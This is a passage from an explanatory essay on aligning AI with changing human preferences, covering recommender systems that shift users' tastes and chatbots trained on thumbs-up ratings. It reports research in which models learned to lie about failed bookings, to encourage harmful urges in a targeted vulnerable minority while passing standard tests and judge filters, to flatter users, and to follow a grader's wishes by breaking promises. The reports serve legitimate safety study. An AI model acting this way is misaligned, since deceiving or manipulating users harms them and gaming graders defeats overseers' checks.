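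Carroll and colleagues think his framework is a significant step forward, but they have two objections. The first is that people may reassess the weights at each new decision. Suppose Aneri starts with equal weights, takes the conservation job and plans to stay. A year later, she cares more about her future selves and gives them a weight of 0.9. When the police renew their offer, she accepts it, although neither job has changed and no self has changed its scores. An assistant following her weights would have to help with the first plan and then help undo it. If it could also influence how much she cares about her future selves, it could change her choice without changing her view of either job.

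Their second objection is that weights and utilities may be hard to separate. Bob's original preferences already include the view that his happiness as a conspiracy theorist shouldn't matter. Giving that later self a separate weight might count the same judgement twice, or overrule it.

Influence can also be shared over time. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues for judging how satisfied each party is over a whole sequence of events instead of after each output. If the parties were Alice's earlier and later selves, her assistant might help with healthy meals six days a week and order fast food on Fridays. Someone would still have to decide whether that split is fair.

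Why a person's preference changed may matter more than when it changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests following people's later answers if they have now thought through all the information, and waiting if their views are still forming. A system can't make this distinction from the timing of the answers alone, so it has to know why the person changed their mind.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

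All of these rules try to combine or choose between preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment shouldn't aim at preferences at all. They reject what they call the "preferentist" approach, in which preferences adequately represent what people value, rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and AI systems should satisfy people's preferences.

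Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, such as the belief that a choice would be unkind, and that assigning a number to each outcome leaves those reasons out. Some of those values may also have no common measure. Rational choice theory covers how an agent should pursue its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. The researchers find it unclear what it would mean to align a system with someone's preferences once those preferences change or conflict between situations.

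They would align a system with norms suited to its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, while a general assistant would follow norms drawn from an ideal of what a good assistant does. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on its norms, and different systems could follow different ones. For example, one norm for assistants might be to help Derek try out poetry if he asks, tell him honestly how life as a poet tends to go, and not keep urging him on once he wants to stop. The assistant could follow this norm without first deciding which Derek is the real one.

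*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, suggests that current research is far from this approach. The researchers recorded what each paper took values to be, including whether it recognized more than one basic value and whether it treated values as measurable. They added a question about whether each paper defined values at all after a first reading showed that few did. Most papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, which can reduce a complicated value to a choice between two answers.

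The sample probably overstates this reliance, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite at least one of four influential works, all closely tied to training on human preferences. Their other concern, which doesn't depend on the proportion, is that as researchers replace human raters with synthetic data and language models that act as judges, people may lose chances to dispute the values that developers train into a system.

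### When the norms change too

Norms also change, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when everyone has an assistant that doesn't keep up. In their model, V is a user's values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that best suits current social conditions. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, these change as follows:

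- The user's values move towards E at a rate w, as the user learns from experience, and towards M with a strength α, as the user talks to the assistant.
- The assistant's picture moves towards the user's values at a rate λ.

If E drifts at a steady speed, the user ends up (1/w)(1 + α/λ) steps behind it. The group's simulations use default values of w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1. With these values, a user would be 20 steps behind without an assistant and 40 with one. Raising α to 0.5 would put the user with an assistant 120 steps behind.

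The user may not notice. However strongly the assistant influences the user's values, its estimate of them lags by 1/λ steps, or 10 here. It therefore seems equally in tune with the user, who has no reason to trust it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They compare the result to Pettigrew's rule with badly chosen weights, because an assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

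In a further version, social norms also follow what people think, so assistants that slow changes in people's views slow changes in norms too. If norms follow public opinion at the same rate as individuals adapt to norms, the norms change at half the speed that outside forces such as technology would produce on their own. With assistants at the default settings, the fraction falls from a half to a third.

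The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so its results show the consequences of lock-in but aren't evidence that real assistants cause it. The model also counts fitting in with current conditions as a benefit, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

One proposal is adaptive alignment. When the user's values are far from E, the values that suit the times, the assistant's pull weakens and it updates its picture of the user faster. In simulations, this helps people recover from a sudden change in norms. But somebody has to tell the assistant what E is before it can measure the distance. Letting developers write a fixed set of values into every assistant has a different drawback. In the model, it draws all groups towards a single norm, even if they have little influence on one another.

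Defenders of preferences can press this point against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues too. The people who negotiate a norm rely on the preferences they have at the time, and they or their children may later reject what was agreed. Carroll and colleagues note that their dynamic-reward model could describe a whole society, with the group's changing preferences in place of one person's. The designer would then have to ask whether assistants should follow the norms people held before using the assistants, the norms they hold now, or the norms they will come to hold.

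Norms still have a practical advantage for Derek. If other people decided what a good assistant does before he started using his, the assistant can't make its behavior count as good by changing his mind. This protection is weaker if those people have spent years talking to their own assistants.

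## Do recommender systems change the tastes they rank?

Bob and Derek are invented, but recommender systems have been choosing what billions of real people see for years. If systems that serve preferences also change them, we should see signs of it in these users.

### From a click to a ranking

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how one of China's largest short-video apps, with over 400 million daily users, fills its feed. When someone opens the app or swipes for more, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It gives each candidate a score,

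Score = f(user, video, context),

and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. The system represents the user by an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes their tastes as inferred from what they watched before. The context includes the user's location and the time of day. To get the score, the system predicts how long this user will watch the video and whether they will like or share it, then weights these predictions according to the company's business goals.

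A company can change how its recommender system ranks items for a user without any change in the user's tastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system predicts a user will watch a cookery clip for 20 seconds and share it with a probability of 0.05, and will watch a political rant for 12 seconds and share it with a probability of 0.2. If a second of watching is worth 1 point and a share is worth 20, the cookery clip ranks first, by 21 points to 16. If the company raises the value of a share to 100 points, the rant ranks first, by 32 points to 25.

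The app plays each video automatically in full screen, so the system gets a reaction to everything it shows. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches around 120 of them for five seconds or more. These reactions update the embedding, which affects the next ranking.

Other platforms work similarly. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) notes that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Such a system treats engagement as a sign that people want to see something, even when they reply because it made them angry.

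### Russell's claim

Russell argues that recommender systems change the people they learn from. In his view, an algorithm that maximizes clicks over the long term will learn to make people more predictable, because it can then show them things they will reliably click on. He adds that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the process may be contributing to polarization.

Russell is right only if a system can score higher by changing people, it can learn how to change them, and real systems have done so. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence.

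There is a strong case that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A platform may have more videos for one taste than for another, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. YouTube and Meta have both worked on training recommenders with reinforcement learning, which can target long-term engagement.

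It is less clear that today's systems can learn to do this. Changing someone's tastes is slow and hard to predict, while showing them what they already like gets clicks immediately, so in training those immediate clicks could far outweigh any gains from changing tastes. Extreme content may also get clicks immediately, in which case a system would learn to show it even if it changed nobody's tastes. And a recommender that introduces someone to a channel they enjoy will get more clicks later without having changed what they want.

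### A simulation with a penalty

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a recommender would change its users before they release it. In their model, a list of numbers uₜ represents a user's preferences at step t, and another list xₜ represents an item. The item's value to the user is uₜ·xₜ, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The user sees a selection of items and tends to pick one with a high value. The method has four steps:

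1. A neural network learns from records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose. It estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule about how people choose turns the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. The network learns by comparing its predictions with the actual choices, so nobody has to observe the preferences directly.
2. The designers run the network forward with a new recommender. The recommender offers a selection, the simulated user chooses, the network updates its estimate of their preferences, and the cycle repeats.
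3. They do the same with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural" preference shifts.
4. They measure how far the new recommender moves people from preferences the designers consider safe, such as the natural ones.

Ideally, "natural" would describe how someone's tastes would develop if they could see and digest everything available. Nobody can observe that, so the random recommender is a stand-in. It at least has no strategy, though a stream of random videos would affect people too.

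The distance measure is

D = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − vₜ·xₜ],

where uₜ is the user's preferences under the new recommender, vₜ is the safe preferences they might have had instead, and xₜ is the item they chose. If a user values a video at 8 but would have valued it at 1 without the recommender's influence, that video adds 7 to the distance. D is large when people enjoy their feed only because the feed has changed them.

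Carroll and colleagues penalize such shifts by training the recommender to maximize the sum of three scores for the items it chooses. The scores measure the value of the same items under the user's current, initial, and natural preferences. Items that the user would value only after their preferences shifted therefore score much lower.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, because checking the method requires knowing people's true preferences. The users began with similar tastes and shifted them partly towards whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. Users whose tastes fell in two parts of the possible range chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. The table shows average totals over 1,000 runs, where the researchers used the users' true dynamics for both training and scoring.

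| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users away from their original tastes and into one small region. Judged by their original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

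With the penalty, the long-term recommender avoided most of the shift in users' preferences, while its engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that score, so the increase doesn't show that users were two and a half times better off.

A real company wouldn't know its users' true dynamics. When the researchers trained the long-term recommenders on the learned model instead, the true combined score was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's score at 7.17, but it still ranked the two correctly.

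Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The results therefore show that such a system can learn to do this under the right conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. The penalty would also apply to welcome changes that only the recommender could bring about, such as a new interest in astronomy.

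### A campaign to send people to bed

In a field experiment in spring 2022, a Chinese video platform had 28 celebrities record short videos reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The system added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users, until one of the videos had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

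The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the bonus than in the other group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of videos about games in the bonus group's feeds was also about 4 per cent higher than in the other group's, and the share about books was about 2 per cent lower.

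Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to find out that they liked it. The reminders produced new evidence, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos and related material. On this account, the reminders changed the system's estimate of users' tastes without changing the tastes themselves. Users also became more likely to play what the system showed them in almost every category. The feed may have suited them better, or they may have acquired new tastes or a habit of staying up. Viewing records can't easily separate these explanations.

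The difference between discovering a taste and creating one may also be less sharp than it sounds. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns what she likes only by trying things, while a provider decides what she gets to try. She learns her preferences if her experiences vary enough, but if they are too alike, she learns little from each new one and may never find out what she likes. A recommender can therefore affect what people want by leaving some options out.

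### Experiments on political feeds

Independent researchers have mostly studied politics, where they can survey people's attitudes as well as track their clicks. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments from summer 2024 in which a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, while people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The reordering also affected anger and sadness while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. Engagement did not change significantly.

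*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 participants. Some favoured constructive posts, for example, and another added news from a range of reliable outlets. Together, they reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so changing people's phone feeds as well might have had a larger effect.

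Stray and colleagues list four other experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, that found no detectable effect on polarization. Researchers reduced reshared posts, showed fewer like-minded sources, removed political advertisements or restored a chronological feed.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four agreed with the video they had just seen, depending on the participant's group. With the more slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The slant had almost no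 effect on opinions, and the few significant shifts were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, so the experiments can't rule out effects that take months, or effects on a small number of susceptible people. But they show that a recommender can change what people watch without changing what they think, at least at first. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), which also measures consumption, reports that rankings lead audiences to more extreme material when they combine personalization with a reward for engagement.

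### Switching the algorithm on

Most of these experiments altered or removed an algorithm that people had already used for years. If the algorithm had changed people early on, removing it might not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Around a quarter of these users had previously chosen the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

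Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

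The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who were not switched. The chronological feed still shows posts from accounts that users followed while the algorithm was on, so the algorithm's influence can continue after it is switched off. People whose algorithm was switched off kept following the same kinds of accounts.

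This is the best evidence here that a feed can have lasting effects, but the researchers inferred the persistence by comparing two groups that had already chosen different feeds. They didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same group. They adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways nobody measured. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on also comes from only about 1,200 people.

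### Have recommenders changed what people want?

The experiments show that feeds can change what people watch, whom they follow and, slightly, some of their political opinions. But opinions can change without a change in tastes or values. For example, a user who learns something new about the war in Ukraine may change their view of it while caring about the same things as before. The University of St.Gallen, where a co-author of the X study works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than a several-week experiment allows.

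None of these experiments tested Russell's specific claim, because none measured whether people became easier to predict. X's algorithm made users more conservative on some issues, but it also showed them more conservative posts. Those posts would be enough to explain the change, even if the change did not benefit the system.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a long-term or a short-sighted recommender for several months, then give both groups the same random selection of items. The selection has to be the same because otherwise the recommender's own relearning could look like a change in the user, as it might have with the sleep reminders. If the long-term group chose differently and more predictably than the other group, the recommender would have changed their tastes in the way Russell describes. Platforms can run experiments on the necessary scale. *The Value of Personalized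 Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment that divided roughly eight million Netflix users into eight groups and, for five weeks, recommended each group more titles from a different category, such as films or unscripted shows.

Even that test would miss changes that affect a whole platform. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, which will also appear in the control group's feeds. Milli and colleagues give this as a reason experiments on individual users could find no effect even if algorithms had changed public debate.

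### Ranking by what people say they want

Designers could also rank posts by what people say they want to see instead of what they engage with. Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about the top ten tweets in their algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (by 0.18 standard deviations).

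The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from leaving out tweets from the other side. Compared with the algorithm's feed, it contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced this problem. The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

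People can also describe their values instead of rating each post. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 X users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers have built a browser extension that reorders feeds by users' stated values. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, warns that the extension could produce feeds that mostly echo people's tastes.

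Feeds designed for the good of society can give their users a worse experience. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, users reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of the rankings that added news or added posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that added news was also one of the two that most clearly reduced hostility between the parties.

Platforms already use stated preferences to some extent. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies predict users' answers to survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and that ranking by these predictions can help retain users. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks, so ranking still depends mostly on engagement.

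Surveys can correct for clicks that people regret, but people's answers, like Alice's cheerful orders for fast food, may reflect tastes that the system has changed.

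## What do chatbots learn when they are trained on users' approval?

Many chatbots let people rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, so developers don't have to infer approval from clicks. These ratings are free and plentiful, and a company that trains on them can hope for more satisfied customers. A machine in an assistance game would treat a rating as one piece of evidence about what its user wants. A model trained to maximize ratings is instead rewarded for any reply that wins approval, including one that wins it by misleading the user.

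### Why ratings mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why people may rate a bad answer highly. People like to hear that they are right. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. People whose chatbot endorsed their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that explained their thinking more fully. The third chatbot, an ordinary one with no special instructions, had much the same effects as the one that agreed.

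People's appetite for flattery seems to have a limit. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people consulted chatbots about a range of decisions. When the chatbot was instructed to be more flattering than usual, people found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users like.

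People also tend to rate an answer before its consequences arrive. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit their job, they can press thumbs up that evening but may not know for six months whether the advice was good. Users can also rate only what they see. If an airline's system returns an error and the assistant says the flight is booked anyway, the traveller can't tell until they get to the airport. Williams and colleagues add that some users may rate dishonestly because they want to train the model to misbehave.

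### Training on simulated thumbs

To find out what a model learns from such ratings, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. They repeated the following steps until its ratings stopped rising:

1. The model talks to a large number of simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate its replies.
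3. The training method makes replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks to a new batch of users.

The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a verdict on each reply, not the paired comparisons of standard RLHF. The researchers tried it in four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and give high ratings to replies that support it. The model learned to encourage them, and even offered advice on how to go about it.
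- In *political-questions*, the wording of a question gives away the user's opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.
- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool fails, and users give low ratings if they hear about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
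- In *action-advice*, users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more of the simulated users went ahead.

Before this training, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some of the action-advice ones. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the method explores only by randomly sampling the model's own replies.

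### Two users in a hundred

Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran therapy-talk again with a mixed population, in which most users gave high ratings to sound advice and a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges. Each conversation began with background on the user, which suggested that those in the minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to single them out when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

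A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that 98 of 100 users press thumbs up only for sound advice and the other two only for encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, while one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart gets all 100 by encouraging only those two. The developer sees satisfaction rise from 98 to 100 per cent, and anyone who reads a random sample of conversations will find nothing wrong with nearly all of them.

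Standard tests missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. For the model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users, the scores didn't change at all.

### Remedies that backfired

Mixing conventional safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when they made up to three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the safety examples had worked.

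The researchers also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried worked best in every setting. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to recognize as harmful. In therapy-talk, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones it let through.

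The model's written reasoning, which it had not been trained on, gave some warning. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before replying, it almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. Quite often it was willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own good, but it rarely stated an openly harmful motive.

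These experiments used a small model and simulated users, whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The researchers concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. They got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the original model's quirks don't explain the effect. They also tried longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse. The study can't show how many real users give ratings of this kind, though the result for 2 per cent suggests that there needn't be many for the effect to appear.

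### The GPT-4o update

A real case occurred in ChatGPT about six months later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

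OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

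The checks before release failed in much the same way as those in the simulation. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' opinion. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over such problems even when user metrics look good.

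This is weaker evidence about ratings than a controlled experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that people come to regret. But as Carroll and colleagues showed with recommenders, a system that optimizes over a longer period also has a stronger incentive to change its users into people who are easily satisfied.

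### Pleasing the grader

A model trained on approval might pick up habits that happen to score well, such as a warm tone. Or it might learn to work out what its grader wants, whatever that is, and provide it. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell this second kind of model from one that does what its developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers code with double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents,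 the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

gap = (share of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share of double quotes when users prefer them).

If the first copy used double quotes in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent (invented figures), the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only users' preferences would have a negative gap.

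The researchers applied the method to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run for a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at later stages, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This shift was clear in some tasks and uncertain in others. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training.

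Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and its task then turned out to require that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

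The late-stage model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it the behaviour behind the 87 per cent figure. Its responses to them show that its honesty had come to depend on what it thought would score well. In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

The grader in this study was an automated program for scoring code, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may look for what a grader rewards in one kind of task and not in another. The study therefore doesn't show that chatbots seek thumbs up in this way. It also covers one training run and mostly short tasks. But if a chatbot learned the same habit from user ratings, it would give frank advice only to people it predicted would reward frankness, as the therapy-talk model did.

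### Sycophancy in 2026

Recent measurements of sycophancy in current models differ, largely because they test different things. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that several recent models score at or near zero on an older set of sycophancy questions, and treats this as a sign that the test has become too easy. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 replies from Google's Gemini models on a scale from 1 to 5 (most sycophantic). Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, while the generation between them was more sycophantic.

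Models that pass short tests often give in when a user persists. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who was confidently wrong and made a new argument in each message, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a factual mistake, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half assumed a stereotype was true. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the tested model ended up asserting the user's false belief as its own view.

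| Model | Factual mistake, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

Between 2 and 8 of the 100 factual conversations went wrong at the first reply, which suggests ignorance rather than flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 was both tested and used as the judge, so its own figures may be biased, though a human checker agreed with 88 per cent of its verdicts. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but people do return repeatedly to a grievance or a plan.

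Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50 to 89 per cent of these turns, the correct answer still appeared in the reasoning. They conclude that these models knew the correct answer and chose to please the user. Williams and colleagues would urge caution, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its reply.

Developers can reduce sycophancy, but they may overcorrect. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to discourage, dismiss or moralize. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent.

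All chatbots seem to tilt somewhat towards the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, each mentioning which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for that leaning than against it. The tilt has shown no significant upward trend since 2024, so competition for users doesn't appear to be making it steadily worse.

### Agreeing with a wish or changing it

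A chatbot can win approval by agreeing with what people already want, or by changing their desires or behavior so that they rate it more highly. Most of this evidence concerns agreement. The simulated therapy users already had the urges that the model encouraged, and the users with political questions already held the opinions that it endorsed. Tang and colleagues instructed their simulated user never to change its mind.

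The action-advice and booking experiments come closer to showing that a model can change users' preferences. In the first, the model swayed undecided users towards a harmful choice, and in the second, it tried to talk users out of a trip they had asked for. Users rate a conversation after it may have changed their preferences, so the model can earn a better rating by changing them, as it can under the final-reward rule. But the users in these experiments were language models, so the results show that training can teach such tactics, not how well they would work on people.

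A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Someone with an urge to drink might have lost it by the next morning, but a chatbot that encourages them may make the urge last, which counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports a Stanford study of 2,405 people by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict, people were surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, 50 per cent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent in the other group. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so training on their ratings would have rewarded flattery.

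Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, then let some of them consult a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet consulting it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. They also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

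The two studies made different comparisons. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one told not to flatter, and had no group that decided without AI. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their own chatbot more flattering, it too left people closer to their original leanings than the ordinary one did, and about as close as people who had consulted no chatbot. They think people discount the flattery they are used to and learn from the facts and arguments that come with it. People who used AI less than once a week moved less from their original leanings, perhaps because they had not yet learned to discount the flattery.

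## How much do conversations with AI change what people want and value?

People who consult a flattering chatbot tend to keep the view they started with or become more certain of it. Researchers have also tested chatbots that argue against people's views, steer their decisions or help them think. Their experiments measure beliefs about facts, attitudes to policies, values, and choices, any of which can change without the others changing. Evidence about values is most relevant to whether AI changes the preferences it serves, but there is less of it than evidence about beliefs.

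### Beliefs

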